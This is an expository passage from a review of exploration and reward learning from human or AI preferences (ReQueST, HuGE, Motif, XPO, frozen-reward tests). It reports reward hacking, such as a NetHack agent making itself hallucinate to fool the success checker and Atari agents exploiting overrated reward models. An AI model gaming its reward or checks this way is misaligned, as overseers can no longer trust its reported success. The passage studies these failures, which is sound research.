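Seeking out uncertain rewards, RUNE's central idea, made almost no difference once the agent also sought out uncertain dynamics. This suggests that the agent's main difficulty was learning what its actions do, and that it learned a good deal about the reward in the process. The evidence isn't strong, because results on individual tasks varied a lot and clips were still chosen using reward uncertainty. The choice of clips mattered more here than in Atari, perhaps because deliberate exploration produced more varied clips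 to choose from.

The agent plans only a short distance ahead. In three tasks, lengthening the plan from 7 to 11 steps improved results but took considerably more computation. The first key in Montezuma's Revenge is about 70 decisions away, so the agent would have to rely on its value function for most of the route.

### How far the robotics results carry over

The success rates for these methods come from experiments with simulated robots and scripted teachers. In most of these tasks, a standard learner does well when given the true reward, so exploration is much easier than in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where plain DQN fails even when trained on the game score.

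The scripted teacher also gives more help than Ibarz and colleagues' oracle could. Meta-World's rewards rise as the gripper approaches the object and as the object approaches its target, so a teacher that compares clips by this reward can nearly always rank them, and its labels already contain shaping. In Montezuma's Revenge, the oracle labels almost every pair of clips a tie until the agent picks up a key.

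The experiments therefore show that deliberate exploration saves labels and practice when progress is visible in short clips. They are weak evidence about tasks where short clips don't show progress. A useful test would be whether any of the same methods, run in Montezuma's Revenge with Ibarz and colleagues' oracle, finds the first key without demonstrations.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

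All the methods so far wait for the agent to do something before a person can judge it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, remove that requirement. Their method, ReQueST, first collects random play and trains a generative model on it, which can produce new sequences of states. It then constructs a hypothetical sequence τ by maximising

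$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the generative model and J measures how useful a label would be. A large λ keeps the sequence realistic, and a small one allows stranger sequences if they are more informative.

ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

- High disagreement between reward models, to find behaviour on which a label will change the predictions.
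- High predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of.
- Low predicted reward, to collect examples of dangerous behaviour.
- Large distance from the sequences labelled so far, to cover more of what is possible.

The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing clips. Once the reward model is accurate enough, an agent uses it and the dynamics model to plan.

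Reddy and colleagues built a small navigation task to show why this matters. A square contains a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, so it almost never comes near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

They compared ReQueST with two methods that were limited to labels on real behaviour, one following the current learned reward and the other acting at random. Neither method learned about the trap, and their agents fell into it in 75% of attempts and never completed the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent avoided them all.

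The synthetic clips also exposed an error in the reward model. The agent had a few demonstrations of moving up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model at first predicted that continuing past the goal would earn even more reward. When ReQueST maximised the predicted reward, it produced states in the far corner, which the user marked as neutral. These labels improved the reward model before any agent could act on the error.

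Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the experiment to favour hypothetical behaviour. When they tested the agents from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The users were simulated. The navigation task came with a ready-made dynamics model, so the software could place the agent anywhere in the square.

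ReQueST also did better than the methods that used real behaviour in a car-racing game, where it had to learn the model from images. Realistic sequences worked best there. Removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance the most, because the car seldom leaves the road and so provides too few examples of bad driving.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the difficulty would move from the reward model to the generative model. Random play rarely gets past the first room, so a generative model trained on it could not be expected to show the second. ReQueST can supply missing labels for situations whose familiar parts the agent seldom combines, but it cannot show the labeller things absent from its training data. Reddy and colleagues suggest training the generative model on demonstrations, or updating it as the agent improves.

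### Letting comparisons steer without setting the goal

In the earlier corridor example, an agent paced back and forth because it treated approval of progress as something to collect. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, avoid this by using human judgements only to decide where to explore. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), works on tasks in which the agent has to reach a specified goal state:

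1. A person sees two states the agent has visited and picks the one closer to the goal.
2. A network trains on these answers with the Bradley-Terry model and estimates a distance f(s, g) from any state s to the goal g.
3. The software picks a visited state to return to, favouring those with a small estimated distance.
4. The policy tries to get back to that state, and from there the agent acts at random.
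5. The policy trains on the recorded behaviour, with no reward model.

The last step uses hindsight relabelling. If the agent passes through A and later arrives at C, its actions are an example of how to get from A to C, even if it was trying to go elsewhere. The policy is trained to imitate such examples, so it learns from every episode.

In step 3, the probability of choosing a state is proportional to

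$$e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}$$

If α is 1 and three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 5, their probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. If people wrongly rate a dead end as the closest state, the agent wastes many attempts there, but it still explores from the others. It learns only how to reach the dead end, not that being there is worth anything. A reward pit cannot form in the same way, because the policy's training never adds up the human's approval.

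Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including mazes, block stacking and a kitchen. With synthetic comparisons, HuGE beat both a method that used human preferences as a reward and one that explored without guidance. When they added noise to the comparisons, HuGE took longer to learn but still succeeded.

They then recruited 109 people in 13 countries to guide the kitchen robot. The volunteers gave 2,678 labels, and giving the recommended 30 took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned better from these labels than from synthetic ones. Ibarz and colleagues' agents did worse with human labels in Montezuma's Revenge, so it is encouraging that guidance from untrained people can help when it is not used as the reward.

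HuGE also worked on a physical robot. Starting from five demonstrations, the robot learned to pick up and place an object using about 130 labels over 20 hours of practice, and to draw using 150 labels over 6 hours.

Like *Go-Explore*, the method builds on partial progress by returning to promising states. It doesn't need to restore a saved position because the policy returns to these states itself, but every episode must begin from a normal starting state. In a game full of traps, the policy would therefore have to learn to complete the first part of the route reliably before it could explore the next.

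The main drawback of this separation is that somebody has to specify the goal as a state. That is possible for "the character is holding the key" but not for "do an elegant backflip", and goals like the backflip were the reason for learning rewards from comparisons. HuGE therefore handles exploration difficulty well in tasks with a clear end point, but it is only a partial solution for reward learning in general.

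### Preferences from a language model

People have to watch clips to judge them, but a language model can judge short descriptions very cheaply. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Motif*, a method for NetHack, a dungeon game with a new layout every time and long stretches without reward. They showed pairs of the game's messages, such as reports of finding or fighting something, to the language model Llama 2 and asked it which was better. A reward model trained on the answers then gave the agent an extra reward while it played.

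The language model's training data included text about games like this, so it could recognise progress long before the agent scored. Klissarov and colleagues also reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same episode, which limits how much an agent can gain by repeating one rewarded event.

An agent trained only on this learned reward scored higher in the game than one trained directly on the score. Agents trained on both rewards made progress on tasks where no earlier method had made any without demonstrations. This is better evidence about hard exploration than the robotics results, because the game's own reward really is sparse. It also shows that preferences can make exploration easier than the true reward does, if the labeller knows which early steps matter.

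One of the tasks also led to reward hacking. The agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. It learned to make itself hallucinate instead, which gives monsters random appearances. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the program that checked the task counted this as success. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition, because the two rewards led to this behaviour only when combined. Better exploration had made the agent more likely to find a flaw in the definition of success.

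### Whether preferences are inherently harder to learn from

In theory, learning from comparisons need not require more exploration than learning from rewards, despite the failures seen without demonstrations. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to turn many preference problems into ordinary reinforcement learning with little or no extra overhead.

Wang and colleagues' main idea is to compare new behaviour with one fixed reference trajectory. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of answers that favour the new trajectory into a difference in reward between the two. Enough comparisons yield an approximate reward, which any algorithm that tolerates small errors can use. Wang and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can explain, such as circular ones, by treating the problem as a game between two players.

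This only works if labellers are inconsistent in the way the formula assumes. Ibarz and colleagues' oracle always gives the same answer for the same pair, so asking it again reveals nothing about the size of the difference. The result is also about complete trajectories, but the Atari labellers saw clips of less than two seconds.

More importantly, the reduction leaves the exploration problem unchanged. An algorithm that needs a trillion episodes to find the key when given the true reward still needs about a trillion when given preferences. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the failures in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random exploration was inadequate to begin with. It rules out the claim that preferences make exploration much harder for every algorithm.

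Nabail and colleagues prove a related result for optimistic planning. They measure regret, the total reward the agent misses over N episodes compared with the best policy:

$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n)\big)$$

Under their assumptions, regret grows more slowly than N, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. In the most favourable case, regret grows roughly like √N, so 100 times as many episodes reduce the average loss to about a tenth. An agent that never finds the key loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to N.

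The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best plan and that its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. It also models the reward and dynamics as Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty is well understood, whereas the experiments used neural networks. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say that the proof could deal more explicitly with learning from preferences.

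### When the current policy never samples the best answer

Language-model training offers a simpler setting in which to see what deliberate exploration adds. A popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model π directly on comparisons between answers, and treats

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward for answer y to prompt x, up to a constant. Here π_ref is again the base model, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. In the online version, the current model writes two answers, a labeller picks one, and the model trains on the result.

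Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can be extremely slow even with only two possible answers. For example, suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, β is 0.05, and the base model gives the good answer with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000 attempts. The best policy, allowing for the penalty, multiplies the odds of the good answer by e^(1/β), or e²⁰. The new odds are e¹⁰ to 1, so this policy gives the good answer more than 99.99% of the time.

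But online DPO starts from the base model, so at first nearly every pair consists of two identical bad answers. Such a pair carries no information, so the policy doesn't change. On average, the good answer first appears after about 11,000 comparisons. If β is halved and the base model gives the good answer with probability e⁻²⁰, the best policy still nearly always gives it, but it takes over 240 million comparisons on average to appear. In general, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with 1/β.

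Xie and colleagues' remedy, called XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{XPO}} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The answers ỹᵢ come from the base model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises the loss, so the extra term lowers the probability of answers the base model typically gives and raises that of others. In the example, nearly every ỹᵢ is the bad answer, so the bonus makes the good one more likely until it appears in a comparison and is labelled as preferred. If the unfamiliar answer had been worse, training on the labels would have lowered its probability again.

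The bonus is another form of optimism. DPO's implicit reward compares each answer with what the policy could achieve overall. Lowering the probability of typical answers is equivalent to assuming that some other answer is better, until comparisons show otherwise. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, XPO needs a manageable number of comparisons even if the base model rarely gives the best answer.

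This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result that any algorithm which works by sampling needs many samples when the base model has poor coverage, because their result counts samples from the model and XPO's counts comparisons. XPO needs fewer comparisons, but its proof assumes that training can find the policy with the lowest loss, however much computation that takes. Finding that policy is easy when there are only two possible answers, because avoiding one means giving the other. With long texts, probability taken from familiar answers can go to an enormous number of alternatives, nearly all of them nonsense, and the bonus alone does not indicate which of them are worth labeling.

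## Do these failures count against reward learning?

An agent with a learned reward can score badly because it never finds the behaviour that deserves reward, or because the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour. Better exploration helps with the first problem, but with the second it may only help the agent find more of what the reward model overrates.

### When the search is to blame

The natural defence of reward learning goes like this:

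1. The same learner also fails when it trains on the true reward.
2. The learned reward ranks behaviour much as the true reward does.
3. So the fault lies in the search and not in the reward.

The argument needs both premises, because a learner that fails on the true reward may also have a bad reward model. Better exploration would then only expose the problem with the reward model.

Ibarz and colleagues checked the ranking in all nine games. They took an agent and a reward model from a successful run, stopped training both, and added up the predicted and the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and overall level, plotting one set of totals against the other gives a straight line. Models trained on the oracle's labels mostly came reasonably close to this, especially over 1,000 steps, where predicting a reward slightly too early or too late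 matters less.

Enduro with synthetic labels fits the argument. A2C also scored nothing when trained on the true score, and the reward models that Ibarz and colleagues trained for this game matched that score well. The match is indirect evidence, because they measured it on the play of DQN-based agents that had demonstrations. A2C's own reward model was trained on clips of much worse driving and may have been less accurate. But A2C's failure with the true score already explains its failure with the labels, as long as "search" includes both reaching a lucky success and learning from it.

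The argument shows only that the learned reward was no worse than the true one. A different reward might still have worked, because a reward can describe a task correctly and still be hard to learn from. In Enduro, for example, A2C learned the game with a reward learned from human labels.

### Where the defence fails

Both premises are false in Montezuma's Revenge with human labels, where the failure came from the learned reward itself. With the same demonstrations, the learner did much better when trained on the true score than on a reward learned from human labels. The reward model trained on those labels also failed to match the score, while the one trained on the oracle's labels matched it.

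Some of the mismatch came from labelling mistakes and some from the labeller's dislike of deaths, which the game doesn't punish. A person may want something other than a high score, so disliking deaths isn't an error in itself. But the labeller presumably didn't want an agent that stands still, so the labels didn't reflect how much a death matters compared with a key.

The runs without demonstrations are harder to judge. Plain DQN also fails in Montezuma's Revenge when trained on the true score, so its exploration is certainly inadequate, but it is impossible to tell from the agent's play whether the learned reward was also wrong. If the agent never picks up a key, every stretch of play has a true reward of zero and none ranks above another, so a reward model that values keys would fit the comparisons as well as one that penalises them.

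Researchers can therefore check a learned reward only on behaviour that a person or agent has produced. Even a successful agent produces a narrow range of behaviour, and a reward model that matches the score on that behaviour can still be badly wrong elsewhere.

### Whether better exploration would remove the problem

Even if poor exploration caused these failures, better exploration would fix them only if the learned reward leads the agent to good behaviour once the agent can reach it.

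Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside their reward model, even though its reward model had already learned from a full schedule of labels. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell, because the new agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. In the runs that Ibarz and colleagues plotted, the score fell steeply during training. These agents failed because of reward hacking rather than a failed search, since they could already earn points and gave them up for behaviour with a higher predicted reward.

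Ibarz and colleagues had added these same three games because exploration is difficult in them. The overlap could be a coincidence, but in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rare rewards plausibly explain both problems. Rare rewards are hard for the agent to find, and they leave few informative labels, which makes the reward model easy to exploit. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that imprecise timing in the predicted rewards also creates loopholes. For instance, if the model predicts some reward just before the character reaches an item, the agent might gain more by staying near the item than by taking it.

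In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test outside Atari. In one experiment, they used synthetic preferences to teach HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, to run. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the robot practised during reward learning, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each.

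Giving the original agents 8 million steps of practice instead of 1 million made them better but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, the labelled clips showed mostly good running, while with 1 million they covered poor, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives an untrained agent little useful guidance. If so, the new agents' search failed because of the reward, and reward faults and search faults are not fully separate.

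They did not find this effect of practice in small grid worlds, but they found another problem in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the outer room had few labels, and some reward models predicted high rewards in the outer room by accident. Among new agents trained on a single reward network, some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

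Averaging five reward networks solved this, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. Networks trained separately tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. If the mistakes are independent, averaging five of them shrinks the typical error to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 45\%$$

of its size. The original agents performed about the same with one network as with five, so their scores gave no warning that the single networks were unreliable.

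McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward cannot train a new agent, the method has used preferences to learn a policy and hasn't really learned a reward function. This standard is fair if the goal is to reuse the reward with a better learner, but it matters less to someone who only wants the original agent. They also caution that their tasks have very simple true rewards, and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

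### What continued labelling can and cannot correct

Ibarz and colleagues answer the frozen-reward results by pointing out that they found lasting reward hacking only after labelling had stopped. While labelling continued, the drops they saw in the score were temporary, because an exploit that takes up a noticeable share of the agent's play appears in the clips, where the labeller can mark it down. In a game with sparse rewards, even a label that rates the exploit and ordinary play as equal helps correct the reward model.

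However, continued labelling is a good remedy for loopholes but a poor one for exploration difficulty. The agent repeats behaviour that the reward model scores too high, so the labeller soon sees the mistake and can correct it. But the agent avoids behaviour that the model scores too low, so that behaviour doesn't appear in the clips and the labeller can't correct its score.

The frozen-reward results show that better exploration is not enough by itself. It may still help if people keep labelling the new behaviour it produces.

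It is less clear how far the reply applies beyond Atari. Most of the evidence comes from the synthetic oracle, which uses the true score and so never ranks an exploit that earns no points above behaviour that earns some. People can be fooled by such exploits, and the evidence with human labels is only one run per condition. In Montezuma's Revenge, human labels also led to reward pits, even though the labeller gave feedback throughout. Those agents raised their predicted reward through fruitless behaviour, which looks a lot like lasting reward hacking.

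The correction also takes time. Near the end of a full run, the labeller saw about ten clips from every 100,000 steps, or nearly two hours of play. An exploit that filled half the agent's time would appear in about five of those clips, but one that filled 1% would appear in only one clip about every 18 hours of play.

In a game, an error that lasts a day does no harm. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that real tasks can have outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone nearby, that are so harmful that the agent has to learn about them without ever causing them. Feedback on what the agent has already done comes too late to prevent such an outcome.

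With language models, a judge may also be unable to recognise a bad answer. McKinney and colleagues cite work in which a reward model for text predicted human preferences less accurately on the answers it rated most highly. Training pushes the policy towards those answers. More labels can help there too, but only if the labeller is better than the reward model at telling good answers from bad.

### Whether limited exploration protects an agent from loopholes

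An agent that rarely explores may also miss the loopholes. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, develops this idea into an argument about what reward does:

1. Reward changes how likely an agent is to repeat things it has done.
2. No realistic agent tries everything.
3. So training need not produce the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

The policy-gradient update shows why the argument works. The learner tries to increase the average return J by following

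$$\nabla J = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P(\tau)$$

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ, P(τ) is a trajectory's probability under the current policy, and R(τ) is its return. The learner estimates this sum from the trajectories it samples. A trajectory it never samples has no effect on the estimate, however large its reward.

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the best possible policy. In value iteration, one such algorithm, the value of a distant reward spreads back step by step until it affects the choice at the starting point. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take a very rewarding drug they had never tried. He argues that such theorems don't apply to realistic agents, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

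This is right about the learners it covers, and the Atari results illustrate it. An agent trained on the exact score of Montezuma's Revenge doesn't end up pursuing keys, because it almost never gets one. But the argument offers weak protection against loopholes. Suppose each attempt has a probability p_L of finding a loophole and p_G of reaching the goal. The chance that the agent finds the loophole first is

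$$\frac{p_L}{p_L + p_G}$$

If an agent exploring at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of finding a loophole in the reward model and a 1 in a million chance of reaching the goal, it will find the loophole first about 99.9% of the time. Random exploration is unlikely to find rare loopholes, but it will still find common ones, and in a hard game the goal is harder to reach by chance than most of the reward model's mistakes. A designer who limits exploration for safety is therefore likely to stop the agent from reaching the goal before stopping it from finding the loopholes.

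Turner was mainly arguing against the expectation that capable agents will come to care mostly about the reward signal itself, and so prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The loopholes in the frozen-reward experiments don't test this expectation. An agent that repeats an overrated movement in Hero shows only that training reinforced the movement.

His critics dispute how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. For example, an agent that plans with a model of its environment can predict a reward it has never collected and act to obtain it. Turner later added a note that his essay addresses policy-gradient learners, such as PPO, that have no such model.

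Another objection is that the agent may start favouring reward over the task without exploring at all. Real reward signals contain mistakes, so during ordinary training the agent can sometimes earn more reward by doing something other than the task, and gradient descent reinforces whatever earns more reward. This objection is stronger the more often the agent encounters such mistakes.

Pretraining weakens the protection further. Turner has since acknowledged that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start. A pretrained model can produce both useful behaviour and sophisticated exploits that random play would never find.

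### Telling the two faults apart

Failed search and wrong reward can produce the same low score, but a few tests help to separate them.

| Test | Result that points to the search | Result that points to the reward or labels | Possible without a true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same learner on the true reward | It fails there too | It succeeds | No |
| Swap the learner but keep the labeller | The new learner succeeds | Several good learners fail in the same way | Yes, if people can judge the results |
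| Count informative labels | Almost all are ties because neither clip shows any success | Many are informative, but the agent learns the wrong thing | Partly |
| Compare predicted with true return | Both stay low | Predicted return rises while true return stays flat or falls | No |
| Start from a demonstration | The agent now succeeds | The agent reaches the rewarded behaviour and then abandons it | Yes, if someone can do the task |

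None of these results is conclusive by itself. A learner that fails on the true reward may also have a bad reward model, as in the runs without demonstrations. Several learners may fail because they all explore poorly. If predicted and true return both stay low, the agent may not have found what deserves reward, or may have found it but learned too little from it, as A2C probably did in Enduro.

Researchers can count a person's informative labels without knowing the true reward, but the count doesn't distinguish preferences that reflect progress from those that reflect mistakes. Many informative labels can also concern only survival, so someone has to look at what the clips show as well as how the labeller answered.

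Starting the agent from a demonstration affects more than exploration if the recording also trains the policy or the reward model. A cleaner test would use the recording only to start the agent at a saved position shortly before the reward, as Salimans and Chen did. If the agent succeeds from there but not from the beginning, the obstacle was the distance to the reward. If it reaches the key but the predicted reward doesn't rise, the problem is in the reward model.

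Combining tests helps. In Hero, plain DQN succeeded with the true score and demonstrations improved results, which together suggest that the labels covered too little of the game.

Most tasks that call for learning from preferences have no true reward to train on or compare predictions with. Without one, there can be no synthetic oracle either, so it is harder to tell whether a labeller made a mistake or wants something unexpected. The best substitute is probably to have people regularly rate whole episodes that were not used to train the reward model. If their ratings fall while the predicted return rises, the agent is exploiting the reward model. If both stay low, poor exploration is a more likely cause.

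These judgements are only as reliable as the people making them. They work well for a backflip, where anyone can see whether the robot landed, but less well for a long computer program, where people may miss a serious fault.

Researchers can also train a new agent on the frozen reward without having a true reward, again with people judging the result. This can reveal loopholes that the original agent never reached. But if the new agent fails to improve even its predicted return, the cause may be that the reward guides an agent poorly early in training, as McKinney and colleagues suspect in HalfCheetah.

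### What alignment researchers concluded

Leike and colleagues present reward modelling as a research direction for making agents behave as their users intend, and they don't claim that it will succeed. They distinguish an incorrect reward from insufficient exploration, which they place under the "reward-result gap". This gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. They note that even with a correct reward, an agent may fail to reach the best policy because it explores too little.

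They treat reward hacking, in which agents exploit the reward model, as a separate challenge. They are unsure whether better reward models can prevent it in practice, and call this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They find the successes in Atari and robotics somewhat encouraging, and recommend continued feedback for the same reasons as Ibarz and colleagues.

They also identify a problem that connects the two faults, which is how to make a reward model accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that it steers the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones. They don't know of a principled solution. The coverage theorems give a reason for this, since labels on one kind of behaviour may give no information about another.

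Reward modelling appeals to Leike and colleagues partly because the user only has to judge outcomes, and the agent has to work out how to produce them. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check but can be very hard to find. One example is finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time, but checking a proposed route is quick.

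In the mathematical version of this comparison, an idealised machine guesses the right solution and the user only has to check it, whereas a real agent has to search for it. People can easily recognise a key in a video clip, but that doesn't help an agent that would need trillions of attempts to reach the key. Exploration difficulty therefore limits what an agent can achieve with a good judge, but it doesn't contradict the claim that judging is easier than doing.

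Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 preference paper, makes a similar distinction in his own writing on reward design. He counts sparse reward among the relatively straightforward problems, though he warns that the learning tasks themselves may be very hard. His example is an agent that has to write an email, where almost every string of characters is equally useless. He counts reward hacking among the harder problems, along with judging work whose flaws the judge can't see. For instance, a person may not be able to tell that the agent copied a picture.

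For sparse rewards, he recommends keeping the task definition unchanged. Partial credit, shaping and demonstrations should serve as early hints, and training should then shift gradually to the actual reward. Leike and colleagues are more willing to change the reward itself. They suggest that, besides expressing what the user wants, it may need to account for an agent's particular weaknesses, for example by steering the agent away from unsafe situations.

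The experiments give some support to both positions. The upright bonus for Ant improved learning without giving the robot a bad goal, so changing the reward can work. The risk is a reward pit, in which the agent keeps collecting approval that was only useful as early guidance. Hints avoid this if training eventually drops them, but by then the actual reward must be good enough to take over. Scores fell when Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out imitation in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the reward was not good enough to replace it.
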